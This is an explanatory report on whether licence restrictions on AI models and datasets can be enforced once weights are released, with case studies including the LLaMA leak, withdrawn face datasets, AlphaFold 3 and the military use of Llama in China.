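# Can purpose restrictions on AI data and models be enforced once the weights are released?

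## What a purpose restriction is and what changes when weights can be copied

A purpose restriction is a term that permits the use of data or an AI model for some purposes and forbids it for others. For example, a hospital might share X-ray images for research but forbid commercial use, or a company might publish a language model but forbid its use for harassment or weapons development. The term is usually part of a licence, which sets out what other people may do with the owner's work. Since 2022, many developers have adopted such terms as a compromise between publishing a model without conditions and keeping it to themselves.

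Purpose restrictions are difficult to enforce because a trained model is a file of weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has the file can run, copy and change the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download the file, whatever the licence permits. A restriction on an open-weight model therefore applies to people the developer has never met, who already have everything they need to ignore it.

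### From dataset to application

Suppose a university collects conversations between shops and their customers and publishes them for research only. A laboratory trains a language model on this dataset and much other text. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. The laboratory puts the finished weights on a model-sharing site under a licence that forbids harassment. A software company downloads them and trains the model further on its own records of late parcels and refunds. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the weights and produces a derivative model. The company sells the derivative to a furniture shop, which may never have heard of the university. The shop uses it to run an application, the chat window on its website.

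The work changes hands three times here, and each owner can attach different terms. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) warned in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that a model may carry a more permissive licence than the dataset behind it. The software company would struggle to discover this itself, because an open-weight release contains the weights but neither the training data nor the training code (Open Source Initiative, *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, 2026). A recipient can therefore adapt the model without being able to inspect fully how it was made.

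People can make a derivative of a model by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models, or training a new model on its answers, which developers call distillation. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote a licence that counts a distilled model as a derivative even though it contains none of BLOOM's weights. The licence does not cover BLOOM's training data.

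### Four kinds of restriction

A research-only release permits research and excludes commercial or operational use. A licence file for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, once included a statement that its weights "are provided for research purposes only". A repository's record of *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) shows this statement next to the text that replaced it. Dataset owners also use research-only restrictions. Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging requires people to accept a "Research Use Agreement" before they use its data.

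Non-commercial terms are looser, since they let a hobbyist or a charity use the work for ordinary purposes that don't involve business. Tencent (2024) released Hunyuan 3D, a generator of three-dimensional objects, under a "Non-Commercial License Agreement". Some companies sell exceptions. In April 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax barred commercial use of its M2.7 model without its written permission, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison of Chinese model licences. Two months later, for its M3 model, MiniMax asked for separate authorisation only when a product had more than 20 million dollars in yearly revenue.

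A behavioural-use clause forbids particular uses and allows the rest, including commercial ones. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for Stable Diffusion's public release, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has a longer list of prohibited uses, including military use, illegal weapons, spam and the operation of critical infrastructure.

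Other limits depend on the user's revenue or location. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model as a service if their group's revenue "exceeds 20 million US dollars" in any twelve months. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, not just revenue from K3, so a large cloud company needs the agreement as soon as it sells access to the model. A licence from Tencent (2025) for a later Hunyuan model "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea", and Meta withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union. The motive for limits by country is often commercial or legal caution. Huxiu reports that MiniMax excluded the United States from the licence for its H3 video model because of a copyright suit by Hollywood studios, and excluded three other jurisdictions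 because their rules were still changing.

The kinds of restriction overlap. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes behavioural-use clauses, also offers research-only versions of its licences in *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses*. The restrictions differ in what an owner would have to know to notice a breach. A company's revenue and location are often on public record, and a company that sells access to a model has to advertise it. But if someone uses an image generator to harass a former partner, only that person and perhaps the victim know about it, and the victim may have no idea which model made the pictures.

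### Where the RAIL came from and what it contains

Most licences with behavioural-use clauses belong to a family called Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. The RAIL Initiative dates from 2019, and Contractor and colleagues made the full case for these licences in a paper first circulated in 2020. Companies and governments had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them, and legislation was slow. Developers who worried about misuse could hold a model back, as OpenAI did at first with the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, but then other researchers could not build on it. Contractor and colleagues argued that courts already know licences, and that the person who understands a model's weaknesses can write restrictions that reflect them. In one of their examples, an object detector works badly in poor light, so its licence forbids use in law enforcement,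 security and surveillance.

The paper also warns against loose drafting. The licence of JSON, a widely used data format, requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", but the paper observes that most people can persuade themselves that they are not doing evil.

The first RAILs covered source code and finished software, and the large test came in 2022 with two models. BigScience released BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, under a licence dated 19 May, and Stable Diffusion followed on 22 August under an adapted version. Open Future noted in *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) that the model could run on most recent consumer hardware. Its licence therefore reached a far wider public than BLOOM's. Four developers who had chosen such licences told McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, in interviews for *On the Standardization of Behavioral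 Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), that they wanted to release their work openly but worried about how it would be used. One added that licensing was not the team's expertise and would have taken resources it did not have.

The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a licence that restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same restrictions. "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it on their own terms, provided they keep the restrictions. A suffix shows what the licence covers, so an OpenRAIL-M applies to a model and an OpenRAIL-D to data.

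BLOOM's licence gives users free, worldwide and perpetual permission to copy, modify and distribute the model, but forbids thirteen uses, including impersonating people, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Its flow-down clause requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include these restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in the agreement governing the next person's use. Offering the model through a website counts as distribution. In the earlier example, the software company could set its own price and terms for the furniture shop, but it would have to forbid the shop to harass people. The RAIL Initiative likens the flow-down clause to copyleft, the open-source licensing method that keeps later versions of a program under the original's terms.

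The sanctions vary more. The sample licence that Contractor and colleagues attached to their paper lets the owner respond to a forbidden use by ending the licence, disabling the software through built-in instructions, and demanding that the user return or destroy every copy. BigScience left this clause out. Its licence grants "irrevocable" permission, and only a patent lawsuit by the user ends any of the rights. BigScience did reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", and it told users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Some users took this to mean that they had to keep upgrading even when a new version was worse, and the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) dropped the requirement. BigCode, BigScience's sister project for models that write software, also removed the word "irrevocable" and made the permission conditional on obeying the restrictions.

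| Licence | Permission "irrevocable" | Forbidden uses | Termination for misuse | Right to restrict remotely | Duty to use latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and colleagues, sample | No | 3, as examples | Yes, with recall of copies | Yes, by disabling instructions | No |
| BigScience, for BLOOM | Yes | 13 | No clause | Yes | Yes |
| CompVis, for Stable Diffusion | Yes | 11 | No clause | Yes | Yes |
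| *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* | Yes | 11 | No clause | Yes | No |
| BigCode | No | 14 | No clause, but compliance is a condition | Yes | No |

Every version includes the right to restrict use remotely, which is the hardest provision to picture in practice. Finished software can contain a routine that checks in with its maker and shuts down on command, but a file of weights is just a list of numbers, and none of the four model licences describes a mechanism for restricting its use remotely. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's reading of the general-purpose version, Mitchell (2023) wondered how far the drafters meant to pursue unethical uses and how far they meant to express concern about them. Whether the wording is legally binding is a separate question, but the drafting history gives some support to this doubt. The strongest sanctions were in a sample written as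 an illustration, and they were gone by the time the licences covered famous models.

### The open-source objection

The open-source movement holds that people should be free to use software for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts the freedom to use a program without asking permission as one of four basic freedoms. Its definition also rules out discrimination against any field of endeavour, so a licence that bars surveillance or medical advice does not qualify as open source, however good the reasons.

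The Free Software Foundation went further in April 2026 and called RAILs unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the foundation as arguing that use restrictions keep people from using a program for good and do nothing about the developer's power over users. A RAIL does not require the developer to release training data, settings or source code, so a model can meet every term and still be opaque to its users. The foundation prefers public support for free software and stronger enforcement of copyleft.

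In yjernite's thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text) complained that one clause affected the whole field. The clause forbade spreading generated text without a notice that a machine had written it, and such a notice would make a hidden message easier to detect. Stable Diffusion's licence later omitted the clause.

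The RAIL Initiative's FAQ states in capital letters that its licences are not open-source licences. It still calls them "open" because anyone may reuse, adapt and sell the work outside the forbidden uses, and it says developers who see no danger in a model should feel free to choose an open-source licence instead. It also argues that open-source licences were written for code and fit models badly. That argument is weaker now that developers can get a licence suited to weights without use restrictions. The Linux Foundation has offered one, OpenMDW, since 2025. Nvidia said in May 2026 that it would adopt OpenMDW for future releases in four model families, according to the project's own post, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026).

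The reply's remaining claim is that restrictions give the developer a means to act against misuse, but that depends on enforcement. If nobody can enforce a clause, it burdens people who read and obey licences, like the steganographer, but doesn't stop a harasser. Contractor and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that large organisations put the licences of their tools through legal review and tend to comply to avoid expensive litigation. A clause may therefore keep a bank or a police supplier from using a model even if nobody goes to court. This is plausible for organisations with lawyers, but it offers little protection against an anonymous individual.

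### Hosted access and the downloaded file

In 2022, people could generate pictures from text with Stable Diffusion or OpenAI's DALL-E. DALL-E ran on OpenAI's servers, but Stable Diffusion's makers "released the whole thing" (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home.

Under hosted access, every request passes through the developer's machines. The developer can keep records, look for signs of a forbidden use, and refuse a request or close the account within minutes. It cannot track what the user later does with the answer. Contractor and colleagues noted that an owner who provides software through the cloud can cut off access, while owners without such technical means have to rely on the threat of legal action, which is slow and costs money.

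The developer has none of this once the model is downloaded. The model can run on a computer without an internet connection. The developer receives no record of the requests and cannot stop them by closing an account. Deleting the original from the model-sharing site leaves every existing copy in place. When Moonshot AI published the 1.56-terabyte weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, anyone with enough computing power could run it "without interacting with its maker", as Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* put it.

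Some arrangements give the developer back part of this control. With a gated download, people must apply or accept terms before they receive the weights, so the developer has a list of the first recipients, but not of anyone they pass the file to. Many users of open-weight models rent them from a cloud company instead of running them themselves. That company can see what its customers do and cut them off, but the original developer can do so only with the company's help. This is one reason a limit based on company size may be easier to enforce than a ban on harassment. Moonshot AI's clause is aimed at a small number of visible firms, and Huxiu, citing Reuters, described Moonshot's early talks in August 2026 with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a share of their K3 revenue.

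An owner who wants a purpose restriction to work on released weights needs a good answer to three questions.

- Does the restriction travel with the copies? The flow-down clause binds people on paper, but each person in the chain has to carry it out. If the software company in the example leaves the ban on harassment out of its contract, the furniture shop may break a rule it has never seen.
- Can anyone see a breach? Contractor and colleagues point out that an owner can spot a stolen photograph online far more easily than unlicensed use of a spelling corrector, and a privately run model is closer to the spelling corrector. They suggest audits and usage reports, which presuppose that the owner knows who the users are. Meta provides an e-mail address for reports of violations. The position paper *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that developers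 still lack adequate means of tracking whether users obey.
- Can anyone stop or punish a breach that has come to light? The RAIL Initiative advises owners to write to the user first, then to ask the model-sharing site to take the offending derivative down, and to go to court as a last resort. A takedown works only against copies on that site. A lawsuit needs a defendant with a name and an owner with money, and an independent developer may have little hope against a large corporation.

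## Research-only models and datasets: what happened after release

Owners were limiting datasets to research long before behavioural-use clauses existed, and a few research-only releases have a detailed public record. These records can show how restrictions fail, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people have little reason to write about a laboratory that keeps to its licence.

### Meta's LLaMA

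Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, under a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 24 February 2023). It decided case by case who could have the weights, and considered applications from university researchers, industry research laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Meta presented the models as small enough for researchers without large computing budgets, which meant that an outsider who obtained a copy could use it too.

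Meta's limit on who could have LLaMA lasted about a week. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March. A torrent spreads a file through the computers of the people who download it, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. A developer known as shawwn on the code-sharing site GitHub then noticed that the leaker had left a personal download link from Meta in the torrent, and published a short script that used it. Meta closed the link within a couple of hours. The developer copied all 219 gigabytes to another server and pointed the script there.

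If this account is right, Meta could in principle have used the application process to identify whose link had leaked, but that would not have undone the leak.

Meta turned to the websites that hosted copies or pointed to them. On 6 March it sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site, which complied. When Meta objected to another copy there, osanseviero posted a public warning about the request in *Legal issue(s)* and asked both sides to comment publicly. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing material. Meta named shawwn's repository in the notice and alleged that most of its forks, the copies made by other users, infringed in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

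The repository held a download script, not the weights, so removing it made LLaMA harder to find but did not affect the torrent.

The developer contested the notice. A draft reply dated 31 March argued that LLaMA's weights were not protected by copyright because they were the product of mathematics and public data. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says that GitHub restores contested material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has started legal action. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, said that GitHub had restored the repository and that Meta appeared to have taken no further action. A lawsuit would have tested whether Meta owned any copyright in the weights, and a defeat could have weakened its later licences. It is unknown whether this risk influenced Meta.

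In a letter of 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what safeguards it had used, and whether it had considered hosted access instead. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They offered little evidence of harm at that point. The only use of the leaked model they cited was generating profiles and messages for the dating app Tinder, and they described fraud and other crime as easy to imagine. Meta said the leak would not end its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

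On 18 July Meta (2023) released Llama 2 free for both research and commercial use. A list of forbidden uses replaced the research-only limit, which had lasted less than five months. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) mentions bans on using the model for illegal purposes or to harass, mislead or defraud people.

The evidence that the leak forced this change is weak. In its announcement, Meta credited the demand for the first model and the benefits of letting many people test it, and did not mention the leak. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had already called open models key to the company's commercial success. Developers also loosen such terms without a leak, as MiniMax did between its M2.7 and M3 models.

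The leak also did not free businesses to use LLaMA. In the notes to the script, shawwn warned that anyone who sold access to the model should expect to hear from Facebook's lawyers. He also recalled that Artbreeder, an image website, had used Nvidia's StyleGAN model despite similar terms and that Nvidia never seemed to care. This is one developer's impression, but it fits the situation in March 2023, when a private user had little to fear from Meta while a business with customers had to consider that Meta might object.

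### Alpaca and the inherited limit

Ten days after the torrent appeared, a Stanford group published *Alpaca*, a derivative of the smallest LLaMA model, and kept to Meta's terms (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They wanted a model that follows instructions, which LLaMA did poorly because Meta had trained it only to continue text. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than 500 dollars. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these examples for three hours, for less than 100 dollars. Five of the students in the group compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 blind, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and run by the people who had built the model, but it showed what a few hundred dollars could add to LLaMA.

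Alpaca inherited restrictions from LLaMA's licence, which excluded commercial use, and from OpenAI's terms, which prohibited people from using its models' answers to develop competing models. Its developers therefore limited Alpaca to academic research, also citing its lack of adequate safety measures. They published the examples and the training recipe at once but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

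Stanford's notes to the code later describe a "weight diff", also for non-commercial use only. This is a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. A recipient adds the differences to LLaMA's weights to get Alpaca, so the file is useless without LLaMA. Normally, this would let Stanford publish its work to everyone while limiting its use to people Meta had approved. By then, however, anyone could get LLaMA from the torrent.

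Alpaca's training recipe mattered more than its weight diff, because someone with a leaked copy of LLaMA and about $600 could use the recipe to make a similar model without downloading anything that carried Stanford's terms. Taori and colleagues had filtered and watermarked the output of their public demo, but acknowledged that people could get around both measures by training their own model. They soon closed the demo because of its cost and the filter's weaknesses. Closing it was easy because it ran on a server they controlled.

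Alpaca shows visible compliance as well as leakage. Stanford read Meta's non-commercial terms and passed them on to the next user, but the restriction spread only as far as people kept doing this.

### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Some dataset owners restricted use and then tried to withdraw the data entirely. Microsoft licensed MS-Celeb-1M, its face recognition dataset, for non-commercial research and prohibited recipients from distributing it or its derivatives. DukeMTMC contained videos of people on Duke University's campus, for research on tracking people across cameras. Its Creative Commons licence also excluded commercial use but let people share and adapt the data, and its creators did not ask users to identify themselves.

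The MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC datasets disappeared from their official websites in 2019, after investigators and journalists criticised how the creators gathered the images and how others were using them. Microsoft, which created MS-Celeb-1M, said that "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised and acknowledged that the team had departed from the university's rules for research on people.

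In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined what the withdrawals had achieved. They listed the datasets and models that other people had made from the originals and collected the papers that cited any of these. They read a sample of about one in five, recording whether each paper had used the data or only mentioned it. They also searched for copies still online.

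| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset after withdrawal | Still on two public archives | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with original images, still available | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories with models trained on the data, still available | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

The counts of uses come from a sample, so the full totals for 2020 were probably several times higher. Peng and colleagues also call their results lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives missing from their list.

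In an earlier count, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* found at least 135 papers that had used the Duke data since its withdrawal. At least 116 of these relied on derived datasets rather than the original. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, whose makers had cut the videos down to pictures of individual people, apparently by an automatic process, so that researchers could test whether a program recognises the same person in different images. Critics object to that research because of its use in surveillance. The original dataset was meant for a related but different task, so the derivative changed the purpose of the images as well as keeping them in circulation.

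These researchers' continued academic use of the datasets went against the creators' evident wishes but probably did not break their terms. The Duke dataset's Creative Commons licence allowed sharing and did not let the owner withdraw permission from people who complied with it. The copies of MS-Celeb-1M on public archives are harder to defend, because its licence prohibited redistribution. When Microsoft took down the dataset's website, it also removed the licence and left a page of filler text. Someone who found a derived dataset in 2020 had no official page that stated the terms or explained why the original had gone.

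Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only 3 repeated the dataset's restriction to non-commercial research, and the other 18 carried licences that permitted commercial use. A company could download one of these models and run face recognition without handling any image from Microsoft's dataset.

The same thing happened with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose owners allowed only non-commercial research and educational use. The study found nine repositories that offered ImageNet models under commercial licences, and popular programming tools such as Keras and PyTorch included ImageNet models as standard. In online discussions, a PyTorch representative said the project's lawyers thought such weights might be far enough removed from the data for commercial use, but that the project could not publish a definite answer.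 Another participant claimed that almost everyone assumed a dataset's licence did not apply to the resulting models "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

It is unclear how much commercial use this led to. A permissive label on a repository doesn't prove that a business used the model, and Peng and colleagues describe their evidence of commercial use as tentative and anecdotal. They found no clear sign of commercial use of DukeMTMC. It is also unsettled whether a dataset's terms bind the owner of a model trained on it. Their finding about labels is more certain. In 18 of 21 repositories, the owner's restriction was missing from the place where the next user would look for it.

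A third face dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, gradually came into commercial use without any breach of licence, because it had none. Its creators published it as a research benchmark in 2007, when face recognition programs were too inaccurate for commercial use. On the dataset's results page, 3 of the 38 entries added before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, twelve years after release, the creators added a notice that good results on the dataset did not make a program suitable for commercial purposes, but the notice had no legal force.

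### From LAION's research dataset to Stable Diffusion

LAION-5B also moved from research into products, in this case through the sponsors of its owner, the German non-profit LAION. In March 2022 LAION published the dataset, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. The list doesn't include the images, so users have to download them from the original websites. LAION recommended the dataset for research and advised against building finished products on it, but the list's licence permitted commercial use, and anyone could get a copy.

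Stability AI, a commercial company, helped pay for LAION's dataset. It also funded Stable Diffusion, which its developers trained on images listed in the dataset. Five months after LAION published the dataset, the public could use Stable Diffusion for both business and private purposes, under a licence with behavioural-use clauses.

Stability AI did not break a restriction, because LAION had given advice and its licence contained no term that would have stopped the company. But the purpose that had helped to justify collecting the images did not carry over to Stability AI's use of them. A photographer might have accepted a non-profit studying a picture and still have objected to a company selling a product trained on it. German courts have separately considered whether LAION could rely on its research purpose when it copied images.

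LAION eventually took the dataset offline, for a different reason. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in it, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024, but it could not reach the copies people had already downloaded or change the weights of models trained on the old list. Microsoft was in the same position, even though it had imposed a meaningful restriction and LAION had not.

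### AlphaFold 3 and its substitutes

AlphaFold 3 is the closest example of a research-only release whose restrictions have held. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs developed the model, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and how they interact with other molecules. Biologists can use these predictions to study diseases and design drugs.

AlphaFold3's developers at first kept the weights private. In 2024 they described the model in Nature and offered access through a website that limited the number and types of predictions scientists could make, IndiaAI reported. DeepMind said this balanced research access against its commercial interests, since Isomorphic Labs was using the model to discover drugs. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results without the code and weights. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3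 is now more open*, which quotes Nature's coverage, DeepMind quickly reversed its decision and promised a release within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024 and opened a gated download for the weights.

AlphaFold 3's terms are stricter than LLaMA's were. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes a rule that limits both the weights and the model's output to non-commercial use by, or on behalf of, non-commercial organisations. A university laboratory therefore can't run predictions for a drug company and hand over the results. The request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, adds that people may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google, which decides on each request at its sole discretion. Unlike BLOOM's flow-down clause, these terms clearly give no permission to anyone who gets the weights from a third party,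 including through a leak.

Boston University's instructions to its own researchers describe how to apply for the weights. Applicants give the university's web address and are asked whether they plan to share the weights with other researchers there. The university tells them to answer "No". After a few hours or days, they receive an e-mail with a link and download the file. After that, Google depends on the recipient's good faith, as Meta did in 2023.

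No leak on the scale of LLaMA's is publicly known. This may be partly because academic applicants use their real names and have careers to lose, and because far fewer people want a protein-prediction model than want a chatbot. Others also soon built substitutes, which may have helped by leaving less to gain from a leaked copy.

Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1, a model similar to AlphaFold 3, in September 2024, two months before AlphaFold 3's weights were available. It first limited the downloadable version to non-commercial use and later dropped the limit. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under an open-source licence within a week of DeepMind's release. The OpenFold consortium, a group of academic and industrial laboratories, released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, also under an open-source licence. These teams could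 draw on the published description of AlphaFold 3 and large public archives of protein structures, and they trained their own weights.

A drug company can therefore do much of what AlphaFold 3's terms forbid without breaking them, by downloading Boltz or OpenFold3 instead of applying to Google for the weights. If DeepMind's aim was to give Isomorphic Labs a head start, the terms may have worked for some months, but they would have failed as a way to prevent commercial use even if every recipient obeyed them.

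### Leaks, substitutes and unseen compliance

LLaMA was leaked through a torrent, and it was also on course to be replicated. In April 2023 the company Together AI began RedPajama, a project to recreate LLaMA's training data from Meta's published description and release it publicly. Even without the leak, other developers would soon have had the material to build a similar open model. Owners can send takedown notices against a leaked file, but not against someone who builds a new model from their paper. They could publish less about their methods, but that would make it harder for other scientists to examine the work, which is the purpose of a research release.

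Building a substitute takes expertise, computing power and usually months of work, whereas a single careless or rebellious recipient can leak the finished model to everyone at once.

That makes a limit on who may hold the weights more fragile than a limit on commercial use. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the weights on. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or about 10 per cent for 100 recipients, 63 per cent for 1,000, and more than 99.99 per cent for 10,000. The chance of a leak rises in the same way for any small individual risk, and one leak can defeat the access limit completely even if almost every recipient respects it. A ban on commercial use fails only for the people who ignore it, because a leak doesn't stop other companies from obeying it.

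The known cases are weak evidence of how well people comply, because both compliance and breaches often go unseen. The LLaMA leak made headlines, while nobody reported on the approved researchers who kept the file to themselves. Stanford's compliance is on record only because the group published a derivative and explained its licence. If a company builds a product on a research-only model, it won't announce the breach, and outsiders will rarely be able to prove it. Peng and colleagues could count academic papers because academics name their data, but they had no comparable way to check how businesses used the data, which is where a non-commercial term matters most.

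For LLaMA, even the number of recipients is missing. Meta reported more than 100,000 requests for access, but that figure is for applicants, not approvals, and it covers the months after the leak as well as the week before it. In June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved. The answer would at least give the total number of recipients, of whom one is known to have leaked the file.

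## Openly downloadable models with forbidden uses: breaches and responses

A developer who lets everyone download a model no longer decides who holds the weights, so the licence has to limit what people do with them. The best-documented breaches of such licences involve military research and sexual images, and developers could do little about either. In 2026, two developers had more success with milder demands.

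### ChatBIT and the Chinese military

Six researchers in Beijing described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They wanted it to help analyse open-source intelligence, which means information from public sources. Existing language models made up too many facts to be useful for this, so the team fine-tuned a Meta model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects, gathered from the internet. Two of the six worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army, and the others worked at two civilian universities.

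Reuters brought the paper to wide attention on 1 November 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the researchers planned to extend ChatBIT from intelligence analysis to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

Reports differ on which model the researchers started from, and so on which licence applied. Pomfret and Pang wrote that it was Llama 2 13B, released in February 2023. That can't be right, because Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives 18 July 2023 as the release date. The model Meta released in February was the first LLaMA. Mobile World Live, summarising the same Reuters story, called the model "Llama 13B". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, wrote that the researchers started from Llama 2 but cited Meta's paper on the first LLaMA.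 RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, referred to the policy for Llama 3 when discussing the case.

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues call the base model "LLaMA-13B", using Meta's spelling for the first generation. They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot whose developers announced it in March 2023, before Llama 2 existed. The base model was most likely the first LLaMA, but neither detail is conclusive, since people often kept the old spelling for later versions.

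If the researchers built ChatBIT on the original LLaMA, Meta's stricter *LLaMA License Agreement* applied. It allowed only non-commercial research and excluded military purposes, surveillance, and research relating to surveillance. Llama 2's terms were looser on business use, but Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* also prohibits "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". ChatBIT therefore violated Meta's terms whichever model the researchers used.

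The version matters more to the question of how the researchers got the weights. Anyone could get Llama 2 from Meta by accepting the licence, but people without Meta's approval could get the first LLaMA only through the leak. It is unclear how the model reached Beijing. If the researchers used a leaked copy, they may never have agreed to any terms, although Meta's licence treats using the software as acceptance.

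Other Chinese defence work clearly involved Llama 2. Cheung describes a simulation by researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence group, in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made rapid adjustments. The combination improved jamming scores by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at an institute under Norinco, an arms manufacturer under American sanctions, studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

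These papers are better evidence that the ban failed than that China's military gained much from the models. Zhang and colleagues tested ChatBIT with BLEU and ROUGE, which score how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna, but an answer can share many words with the reference and still be wrong. Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. This probably comes from the same comparison, because Vicuna's developers had claimed their chatbot was about that capable. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and Zhang and colleagues did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

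Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the text that most models learn from. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, and the comparison is somewhat unfair because fine-tuning normally takes far less data than the original training. The use of foreign models also went beyond a few academic papers. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, concluded that China's military and defence industry had very likely used open and proprietary models, including foreign ones, to develop intelligence tools.

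Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Neither Pomfret and Pang nor Cheung, who calls the restrictions "paper tigers", mentions any legal action by the company. Such action would probably not have worked. Under the first LLaMA licence, a breach automatically ends the user's permission, and disputes go to the courts in San Mateo County, California, but a military institute in Beijing can ignore both and keep running the model.

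### Meta's exceptions for the United States and its allies

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the companies involved. Oracle used Llama in a tool that condensed aircraft maintenance documents for technicians, while Scale AI was fine-tuning the model to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

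Fortune (2024) thought Meta's announcement was unlikely to be a reaction to ChatBIT, because nobody could assemble so many partnerships in a few days. It did link the announcement to the political mood behind the reaction to the story. The chairman of the House foreign affairs committee had cited the Chinese use of Llama as an argument for export controls, which could have restricted Meta's open releases altogether. Announcing that the models also served the American military was useful in that debate.

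Meta then extended the permission to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in late 2024. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Meta said it would consider further countries in consultation with the US government.

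Meta kept its general ban on military use in the policy for Llama 4, so in effect it forbids military use except by the governments it has chosen and their suppliers. Whether a use breaches the ban therefore depends less on what someone does with the model than on who they are. A programme for planning operations, for example, may be allowed if the US government runs it but not if the Chinese government does.

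The permission is probably valuable to arms companies with legal departments. Clegg does not say whether any of the contractors had held back before the announcement, so we cannot tell how much the ban had restrained them.

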